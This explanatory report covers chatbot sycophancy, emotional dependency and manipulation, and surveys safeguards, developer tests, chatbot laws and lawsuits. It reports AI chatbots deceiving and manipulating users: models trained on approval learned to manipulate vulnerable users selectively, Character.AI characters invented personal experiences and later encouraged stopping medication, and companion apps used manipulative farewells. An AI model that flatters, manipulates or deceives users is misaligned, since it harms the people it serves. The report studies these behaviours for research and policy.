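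Another approach is to change when people judge answers. In ordinary preference training, raters choose between replies before anyone has acted on them. A developer could instead ask users a week later whether the advice had helped. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a simulated version of this with shopping chatbots in *RLHS* (2025). Immediate ratings rewarded a chatbot for implying that a product had a feature it lacked. Training produced more truthful advice when simulated shoppers gave their ratings after learning what they had bought. People who tried the chatbots did better with the one trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it.

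A shopper soon discovers that a television lacks a feature, but the woman may never hear her sister's side, so she could be just as pleased with bad advice after a month as she was on the first night. Later ratings would therefore work better against advice that people come to regret than against lasting delusions or dependency, as was true of the ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied. They also take longer to collect, and the company must record who received which advice.

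A developer might also use a second model to remove manipulative replies from the training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They found that a model trained on users' approval could learn to manipulate only the users who responded well to manipulation and behave normally with everyone else, even when those users were just 2% of the total. Filtering sometimes helped, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Average scores could hide manipulation of such a small group, so developers need to test separately how a model treats vulnerable users.

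### Limits on claims of feeling

A developer can train or instruct a chatbot not to claim feelings, needs or a personal history. The chatbot could still write "that sounds lonely", but not "I missed you". This restriction targets deception directly and could also reduce dependency among users who think the chatbot needs them.

Some chatbots claim to have had human experiences when the stakes are high. For *No license required*, a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a researcher posed as an adult unhappy with their antidepressants and talked to five "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. One replied, "I've been there too", and described taking medication that had not suited it. A patient might give weight to this invented experience when deciding what to do.

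OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related rule that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With users it knows or predicts to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for relationships with people.

Nobody appears to have tested how much limiting chatbots' claims to have feelings would help by itself. Kirk and colleagues varied these claims together with humour, curiosity and general friendliness, so their trial cannot show which of these caused attachment. A direct test would compare two equally friendly chatbots, only one of which claimed to have feelings, and follow their users for several months.

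A strict ban on chatbots claiming feelings would mainly hurt people who enjoy fiction. Someone who writes a love story with a chatbot may want its character to say "I missed you", and understands the line as part of the story. But an exception for role-play would exempt most companion apps. One compromise is to allow such lines in a story but require the chatbot to answer plainly when the user steps out of it. Developers also have to avoid the opposite error of making a chatbot flatly deny having feelings. If it is uncertain whether a machine could have them, that denial also goes beyond what anyone knows.

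### Developers' own tests

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before or at its release. OpenAI's cards include tests of emotional reliance, which measure how often the model's replies follow the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first figures, comparing the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update that October. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) adds a separate test for teenagers and long conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

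| Test of emotional reliance | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, 2025 | 50.7% (GPT-5, August) | 97.6% (GPT-5, October) |
| Long simulated conversations, 2026 | 98.9% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June) | 96.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August) |
| Difficult conversations with under-18s, 2026 | 93.7% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June) | 92.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August) |

The jump in 2025 is large, but OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. A language model graded the replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, outside human experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their comparison used a different older model and covered other mental health problems too, so it doesn't confirm the size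 of the jump.

In the long simulated conversations, the score is the share of individual replies that complied. A small difference in that share can matter over a whole conversation. If a share *s* of replies comply and failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply among *n* is

$$1 - s^n$$

If failures were independent, the chance of at least one failing reply in 20 would be about 20% for a score of 98.9% and 55% for a score of 96.1%. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures lower, and the simulated users were much more difficult than ordinary ones. OpenAI treats the two models as comparable on this test and reports no increase in failing replies when it tried the new model with real users. It did find a statistically significant decline on self-harm. Its later Astra card reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the tests for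 under-18s, including the one for emotional reliance.

Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the behaviours the company investigated, and its 2026 card for Opus 5 reports results on user well-being comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

All of these results are self-reported. The company writes the rules, chooses the conversations and decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests because they do not have the conversations. The tests are still useful for noticing when a new version gets worse, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But they measure only what the model writes, and a user could come to depend on a chatbot that complies with every rule.

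### A second model that watches the conversation

A company can also have another model check each conversation as it happens, and stop the conversation or rewrite a reply if the model finds signs of a one-sided emotional bond. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a test of this. After every message, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 the whole conversation so far and asked five times whether it showed such a bond, because a model's answers vary. They compared three rules for when to step in.

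They used 30 artificial conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a bond, ten showed only flattery, and ten showed neither.

| Rule for stepping in | Bonds detected | False alarms, flattery only | False alarms, neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers are yes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three are yes | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one is yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

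The strictest standard of proof gave a perfect score, but on very few conversations. It made ten detections out of ten and raised no false alarms in 20, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 74% and the true false-alarm rate as high as about 14%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If 1,500 users in a million are unusually attached, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, the system would wrongly interrupt about 10,000 others.

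The bonds in these conversations were probably also too easy to detect. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, and the checks found every bond within the first three messages. In one case the user's opening message was enough, because it told the chatbot, "You're the only source I trust now." Real attachment often develops over weeks, through messages that look harmless one at a time.

The method used about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chatbot, which makes it expensive. It also requires software to examine people's most private conversations. The researchers considered blocking or rewriting replies only in principle and did not test how a lonely person would react to either. Rewriting seems safer, since a wrongly rewritten reply harms a user much less than a conversation that suddenly ends.

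### Guardrails that weaken

Some safeguards work at the start of a conversation and fail later. Hengesbach and Winters report that each of the five Character.AI conversations lasted 100 to 200 messages. The characters at first discouraged the tester from stopping the medication suddenly, but two later supported coming off it and offered a plan. One of these asked at the 48th message whether the tester had talked to a doctor, praised the tester's "bravery" fifteen messages later, and eventually wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

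This shows that the guardrails could fail, but not how often they do. One researcher held one conversation with each character and kept returning to the same wish, so persistence may have mattered more than length. Both organisations also campaign for stricter rules. But OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A likely reason, given by a researcher at Anthropic, is that a model increasingly imitates the earlier messages as a conversation grows, so after 100 sympathetic messages about the harm a drug is doing, it will probably write another.

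Developers can respond by testing long conversations, as OpenAI now does, or by repeating the safety instructions to the model at intervals. They could also restart the model from a short summary of the conversation, though the summary might omit something important. A companion app needs these measures more than a search tool does, because its keenest users have the longest conversations.

### Breaks, time limits and exits

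Other safeguards leave the chatbot's replies alone and change how people use it.

| Change | How it works | Harm it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Break prompt | Suggests stopping after a long session | Use that continues without a decision |
| Time limit | Ends access after a set period | Lost sleep, and less time with other people |
| Easy exit | Accepts a goodbye and sends no message to bring the user back | Manipulation |
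| Referral | Suggests a friend, relative or professional | Isolation and emotional dependency |
| Careful retirement | Gives notice before changing or closing a companion | Distress when access ends |
| Think-first interface | Asks for the user's own answer before showing the system's | Overreliance and loss of skill |

OpenAI encourages teenagers to take breaks from long ChatGPT sessions, but its system cards do not report how many do. Research on gambling gives a rough idea of how well such prompts work. Michael Auer and colleagues studied an online slot-machine site that began showing a pop-up message after 1,000 games in a row. Their 2014 article reported that sessions then ended at that point about nine times as often as before, but still only about 1% of the time. A break prompt is a minor interruption for users, and it may do little for those who find it hardest to stop.

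Time limits are stronger, and they seem to work when people choose them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave American smartphone users a tool for limiting their own future use of social media and similar apps. The tool reduced their use by about 16%, although setting a limit was optional. A limit that a company imposes is riskier, because it could cut someone off during a crisis. It would also fail to help someone who checks every small decision with a chatbot but never stays long.

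There is better evidence for making it easy for users to leave a conversation. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people left much sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a manipulative one. Neutral goodbyes therefore mean some lost activity for the company, with no loss to the user.

An easy exit also means not prompting people to return after they leave. Hengesbach and Winters found that Character.AI sent emails with the subject "Therapy bot sent you a message". The inbox preview showed the beginning of the message, but the email contained only a button leading back to the conversation. The app's messages also had no dates or times, which makes it easier to lose track of how long a conversation has lasted. Adding them would take little work, though nobody seems to have tested whether it shortens sessions.

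### Referral and retirement

Companies already train chatbots to refer people to others. OpenAI's models are meant to encourage a teenager who seems to need support to talk to a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) also includes redirection among its design recommendations. The researchers had surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems, nearly all of whom described being harmed by a chatbot, and held workshops with seven more people whose expertise came from their own experience.

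Developers can easily test whether a model suggests talking to someone, but finding out whether the user does, and whether it helps, is much harder. Most of the young people in RAND's surveys who had sought a chatbot's help with their feelings had told nobody, so a referral could do a lot of good if they acted on it. It could also feel like a rejection, especially if the same phone number appears whenever they mention being sad. Helping a teenager write the first sentence of a message to an aunt would probably do more than telling him to "reach out". Someone with no friends or relatives needs a different suggestion, such as a local group or a helpline.

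The simplest measure when retiring a system is to give users adequate notice, which companies failed to do in most of the cases that Do and colleagues compiled. A company could also let users keep a copy of their conversations, run the old version for a few more months, and let people say goodbye. Few people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt worse after saying goodbye, but they had used the chatbot for a month at most, and no study has compared sudden closures with gradual ones. Running an old version costs money, and is a mistake if the company is withdrawing it because it endorses delusions.

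### Thinking before seeing the answer

An interface can help people use their own judgement by making them commit to an answer before they see the system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make a meal healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to see the suggestion. People who faced these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they still accepted some.

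People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need more help. A company that chooses designs by immediate user satisfaction would drop these, and might choose a flattering chatbot for the same reason.

The experiment measured immediate decisions. The guided mathematics tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested is better evidence about skill, because it largely prevented the fall in exam marks. Such friction makes sense for a student or a trainee programmer, but it would be a nuisance to the blind man who wants his post read aloud, and guessing first would not preserve any skill for him.

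The woman could get the same benefit without a special interface. Before she asks whether she was wrong, she could write down what she thinks her sister would say.

### Design standards

Under two standards, designers should consider such harms before a product goes on sale. The British Standards Institution issued BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. It adapts the method engineers use for physical safety. A designer lists the ethical hazards, estimates how likely and how serious each is, and reduces the risk. The hazards include addiction to robots and deception. The guide also raises the question of whether an emotional bond with a robot is desirable, particularly for children and older people.

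IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from an international engineering association, covers "emulated empathy", the use of technology to detect, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. It applies to software as well as robots, so it fits a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry" better than BS 8611 does.

Both standards are voluntary. A company that follows them may have to write down who might become attached to its product and what it will do about that, which would make it harder to claim ignorance later. The standards cannot specify how warm a chatbot should be, because nobody has established that. Filling in the assessment takes time, and a company could do it carefully and still release a manipulative product. No published study appears to compare products designed with and without either standard, so their effect on users is unknown.

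### The objection from paternalism

Some people will object that adults should be free to have an affectionate chatbot. They will say that nobody limits how many romantic novels adults read, and that a company treats users like children when it decides they have talked enough for one evening. This objection has some force, but it applies much more to some safeguards than to others.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not really voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even free and informed ones. Removing a hint that keeps the woman up at midnight is neither, since she had already decided to go to bed. Training the system not to flatter her does not override her choice either if she asked for an honest opinion. A compulsory one-hour daily limit would be hard paternalism if she understood the risks and wanted to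 keep talking.

A system's claims to love its user lie somewhere between these. An adult who knows the words come from a program, and enjoys them as she would a film, has made a choice that deserves respect. A company could leave such claims off by default and let adults turn them on. But the people most eager to turn them on may include those most likely to be harmed. That is a reason to check on how they are doing, but a weak reason to refuse everyone.

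A more practical objection is that safeguards may take help away from people who have no other. A man on a six-month waiting list for therapy might lose the only conversation he has. For very lonely people, losing a companion could do more harm than keeping it.

This is mainly a reason against safeguards that end conversations or close accounts. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after several families had sued it. That protected teenagers from manipulative characters, but it also cut off any who had been confiding in a harmless one. A warm but bounded reply takes away much less, because the man can still talk at three in the morning and get a kind answer, only without the chatbot claiming to need him.

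Adults can also set their own limits, as the smartphone users in *Digital Addiction* did, so that nobody overrides their wishes. A chatbot could ask the woman on a calm afternoon what time she would like to stop at night, and hold her to that time unless she said something was wrong.

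## What the law requires of makers and operators

Legislators have concentrated on protecting children. Adults mostly get notices, referrals in a crisis, and the same consumer protection as buyers of any other product. None of the laws below requires a company to offer adults a chatbot that will hold them to a bedtime if they ask.

| Law | What it regulates | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Disclosure and crisis response | 5 November 2025 |
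| California, SB 243 | Disclosure and crisis response, with extra duties towards known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, Article 48 | What a chatbot may write to a minor | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Risk assessment, default settings, behaviour and audits, for child users | Most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Dependence, among other things | 15 July 2026 |
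| EU AI Act | Manipulation and disclosure | 2 February 2025 and 2 August 2026 |

### Notices and crisis referrals

New York's companion law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, places two main duties on operators. Section 1702, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires them to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Operators may also say that the companion cannot feel emotion, but they don't have to. Section 1701, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline.

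The law would do little for the woman who talks to her chatbot for half an hour in the evenings. She would see one notice a day and never the three-hour reminder. She might not see even the notice, because hers is a general chatbot and Article 47, according to The Indian Express, covers only systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship".

California's SB 243 similarly covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take breaks. According to CalMatters (2025), a computer industry trade group opposed the bill but supported it after changes, while child-safety advocates withdrew their support. This suggests that the final version required less of companies than the first.

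Both laws allow an operator to run a chatbot that, between notices, flatters adults and tells them it misses them. The experiments on labels give little reason to think the notices will counteract this.

### Twelve features barred for minors

New York's second law regulates the replies themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) on 28 October 2026, adding Article 48. It covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It prohibits operators from providing twelve "unsafe" features to minors.

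| Subject | Barred features |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot is | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| Its relationship with the user | Claiming a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure; any other feature simulating companionship, or deceptive to minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation |
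| Tone | Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions |
| Memory | Using health, well-being or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit material |
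| Engagement | Replies that put engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails |

The act defines output as deceptive to minors if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" them, including those who are "credulous and unthinking". Unlike some definitions of deception, this one does not require intention, so a company could break the rule without meaning to mislead anyone.

Several of the bans match tactics researchers have found in companion apps. For example, "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal and implies a human feeling. But the hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, which kept people longest in De Freitas's experiments, neither expresses a feeling nor flatters the user. The ban on engagement would cover it only if the company already had a guardrail against such hints. California's newer law is more likely to apply, because it requires measures to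 stop a chatbot discouraging a child from taking breaks.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. For a large company, losing a model could cost far more than the fines. The act gives families no new right to sue, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

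The act does not say how to count violations. It applies to features that produce a barred output "at any point" in an interaction. If a chatbot sent a million replies a day to minors in New York and 99.9% of them complied, 1,000 would not. The maximum penalties would total $25 million a day if a court counted each of those replies, but much less if it counted each faulty feature once.

### Who counts as a minor

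Under Article 48, an operator may provide the twelve features to a user in New York only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. A company that never checks ages therefore breaks the law if its chatbot uses a feature such as flattery, even with a 50-year-old.

Until the state issues detailed rules, a company can take a user's word that she is under 18 but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps her anonymous to the company. It may use the information only to determine her age and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires otherwise.

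Business groups opposed this part of the bill. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo by the Business Council, a New York employers' organisation, argued that checking everyone means collecting sensitive data about adults as well as children. It also called the bill contradictory for requiring checks on all users while protecting only those the operator actually knows to be minors.

The two rules can work together. The check is how a company finds out, and the actual-knowledge rule may protect a company that checked properly and was fooled, which according to The Legal 500 could argue that it is not liable. The privacy objection is harder to answer. Deleting the document or photograph promptly limits what a thief could steal, but someone still has to handle it first. People who confide in a chatbot because they are anonymous have the most to lose.

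An adult who refuses the age check would get the version for minors, without flattery or professions of love. Given the evidence on flattery, she might be no worse off without these, but she would also lose the chatbot's memory of her personal affairs.

Under California's SB 1119, operators must either determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. A related law requires operating systems and app stores to tell an app which age bracket a user is in, so each app doesn't have to check ages itself.

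According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, OpenAI automatically moves people to ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are 13 to 17 or its own system estimates that they are under 18. Common Sense Media, which wants stricter rules, says that ChatGPT failed to detect which users were children in its own tests of the product.

### Praise, opinions and a tutor's memory

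New York bars flattery without defining it. California's SB 1119 bars "excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context", in the words of The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The table gives a plausible reading of how each law would treat some of the things an AI tutor might write, such as "Well done!" when a 14-year-old gets an equation right.

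| Message to the pupil | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct. You remembered to change the sign." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Well done!" after a right answer | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| "I think you did a great job on that answer." | Risky, because it is framed as an opinion | Probably allowed |
| "You're the cleverest pupil I've ever taught." | Barred as flattery, and it claims a professional relationship | Barred as excessive praise |
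| "You found fractions hard last week, so let's start there." | Unclear | Needs memory, which is off by default |

Telling a pupil "Well done" when her answer is right is not flattery in the ordinary sense, but a cautious company may not want to depend on a court agreeing. The safest tutor would describe what the pupil did well without giving an opinion of her. Little would be lost, and possibly nothing, because she learns more from specific comments than from general praise.

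The ban on professional relationships is harder to apply. A chatbot that opens with "I'm your maths tutor" seems to claim such a relationship. The act exempts tools that exist solely for customer service, for a business's internal use, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". A tutor that discusses only mathematics might fit the last of these, but the act does not mention education, whereas California's law excludes some educational chatbots.

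The New York tutor can remember that the pupil finds fractions hard unless this is one of the "matters personal to the user". A list of exercises and marks probably isn't. Dyslexia is a health matter, and panic before tests concerns her well-being, so the tutor could not use what she had told it about either in a later session, even one ten minutes later. She would have to explain her dyslexia again every session. Her teacher could enter it instead, since the act restricts only information "acquired from the user", but a child using the tutor at home may have nobody to do this.

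The rule reasonably aims to stop a chatbot from using what someone told it in the past to seem like a friend. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, notes on earlier conversations made a chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend, at least to adults. A rule based on how the tutor uses a past disclosure would suit it better. Such a rule could allow the tutor to use the disclosure for help the pupil had asked for, and forbid using it to build a relationship or prolong the session.

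California requires operators to turn off memory across conversations for children by default. Parents can turn it back on, and somewhat different rules apply from the age of 16. How well this works for a child with dyslexia depends on whether their parents check the settings.

### The dispute over vague terms

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She says this raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, warns that companies could cut minors off from tutoring, homework help and career tools, and that the vague wording may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech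 (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*).

Some of the best-known objections no longer apply. In its memo, the Business Council criticized a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me", and a right for individuals to sue for punitive damages. Both provisions were in an earlier version of the bill but are not in the signed act.

The bill's supporters include more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The group praised the bill for being written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". The best argument for broad wording is that companies can easily design around a precise list. If the law banned only the sentence "I love you", a companion could still write "you're all I think about". Courts have also applied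 broad terms such as "unfair" and "deceptive" to ordinary businesses for decades.

But courts gave those terms their meaning over many cases, and a company deciding what to release in January 2027 has no such cases to rely on. The attorney general can reduce the uncertainty by publishing regulations with examples. Without them, large companies will ask their lawyers, while a small firm that makes a reading tutor may stop serving children in New York. The critics are right that "flattery" and "matters personal to the user" need definitions, but the bans on encouraging self-harm or secrecy are already clear enough.

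### Risk assessments and outside audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors.

The law covers much of the same behaviour as New York's, including simulated romantic interest and claims to be conscious, but it requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent it. One bad reply therefore does not automatically break the law. This suits a technology whose replies are partly random, but it also gives companies more room to argue that they did enough.

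Before releasing a companion chatbot to children, or changing one substantially, an operator must assess the risks and document what it has done to reduce them. Children's accounts start with notifications off and with limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

Independent auditors must then check whether the operator has complied. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, with another every two years. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The state attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, and the public sees only a short summary.

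Outsiders cannot check the companies' own tests, a weakness these audits could fix. But the auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed suitable policies. The audit does not follow what happens to young users, so a company could pass while some of them became dependent. The audits are also a long way off, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Many dedicated companion apps probably earn less than that, and such apps produced most of the manipulative farewells that researchers have recorded.

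Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike in New York, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue if the financial loss exceeds $1,000 or the emotional harm is serious.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported the law. OpenAI already has a separate product for teenagers, so the law costs it less than it would cost a new competitor. A group representing start-ups made the same point against the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

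### Detecting suicide risk

New York and California both require operators to notice when a user may be suicidal. This matters because many young people who seek a chatbot's help with their feelings have told nobody else, so the software may be the only thing able to respond.

The main difficulty, as in detecting emotional attachment, is that serious danger is rare, so even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms.

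The harm from misjudging a user's risk depends on the response. Showing a helpline number to a teenager who does not need it does little harm. Telling her parents what she typed is more serious, particularly if she was writing about them, and a teenager who expects this may stop confiding in anyone. California requires stronger action, including notice to a parent where practicable, only when a threat is credible and imminent. Even then, wrongly acting or wrongly failing to act can do harm.

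Detection also requires software to read private conversations, which conflicts with the aim of collecting less data about children. New York's memory limit makes the conflict worse. Suppose a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Wednesday asks a question that would look harmless from anyone else. A system that could use Monday's message would treat the question differently, but Article 48 bars features that use what she disclosed about her well-being in an earlier session.

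The company could reply that Article 48 does not supersede Article 47, which requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. That argument is weaker for a general chatbot, because Article 47 covers only companions. The state should add an explicit exception for safety checks so that companies don't have to guess.

### China's rules on dependence

China regulates dependence more directly than either state. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft told providers not to make it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their minds or induce dependence. It also required them to:

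- assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and intervene in extreme cases
- remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use
- let users leave an emotional companion easily, and stop when they ask to
- have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatens suicide
- obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor

A regulator can change a draft before adopting it, so these details show what it proposed and may differ from the current rules.

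The rule on leaving is the easiest to justify, because it protects a decision the user has already made. The duty to assess dependence is much harder to carry out. Researchers do not agree on how to measure dependence even with questionnaires, and a company that tried to infer it from chats would have to analyse people's most private messages. Where the state has wide access to company data, some users might fear this analysis more than dependence.

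### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5 applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and three further conditions hold:

1. The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

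The article covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can breach it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The third condition would probably protect most companion apps. A hint that keeps someone talking for two more minutes is manipulative, but two minutes is not a significant harm. The Act's preamble states that harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could argue that a year of such hints adds up to significant harm. That argument would need evidence about long-term users, which researchers have not yet produced.

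Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This clearly covers children and people with dementia. Loneliness is not on the list, so a regulator would have to argue that a lonely man of 40 is vulnerable because of his social situation.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Almost everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr knew this without a label, so a company could argue that the exception covers an ordinary chatbot. The duty matters more for a program that writes to strangers on a dating site.

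Neither article mentions dependence. The European Commission consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

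American states can sue over chatbots under their general consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead customers. In many states, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer was harmed. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts.

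In the suits, the states accuse OpenAI of deception both in what it told the public and in how it designed ChatGPT to behave. They allege that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Idaho's attorney general says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to "feign human compassion and connection", as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. The suits also accuse the company of designing it to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

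The first kind of claim is probably easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal test results. The states also allege a public nuisance, meaning that OpenAI has endangered residents' health, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. To prove this, they will need evidence that ChatGPT caused widespread harm, which the research so far does not provide.

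The states want financial penalties and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands have little to do with deception or dependency, such as a ban on developing self-improving models until OpenAI shows that they are safe.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a small number who spend hours. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media also pointed out that ChatGPT can do a pupil's homework in seconds.

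Some of the allegations may be out of date, because all of them may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer. Their claims remain allegations unless a court upholds them or OpenAI admits them.

Florida was the first to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Its attorney general had already begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI denies any connection and says it has put "industry-leading protections and policies" in place.

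Such cases often end in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state over teenage social media addiction. A settlement like that can change a product faster than a new law can, but it doesn't establish whether the company did what the states alleged.

### The suits over deaths

Families have sued under older negligence and product liability law. Adam Raine's parents filed their case in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that he had already had suicidal thoughts for years. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that month. In December, the estate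 of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the son who killed her, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

These families' claims are harder to prove than the states' claim about misleading statements. The families must persuade a court that the chatbot's design was defective or careless, and that this probably contributed to the death. As with the case reports of delusions, saved conversations can show what the chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without it.

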